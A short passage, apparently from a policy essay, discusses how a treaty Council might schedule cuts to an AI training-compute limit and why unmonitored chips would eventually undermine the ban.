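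The rate would still be a guess. If the cuts were too slow, the ban would weaken anyway, and the Council would again need consensus to speed them up. If they were too fast, because research restrictions were working, the treaty would ban harmless training. Both main powers would then want to pause the cuts and could probably agree to do so. Such a schedule could run for only a few years before the limit fell to a level that unmonitored chips can match. Governments would have to use that time to find more of those chips.
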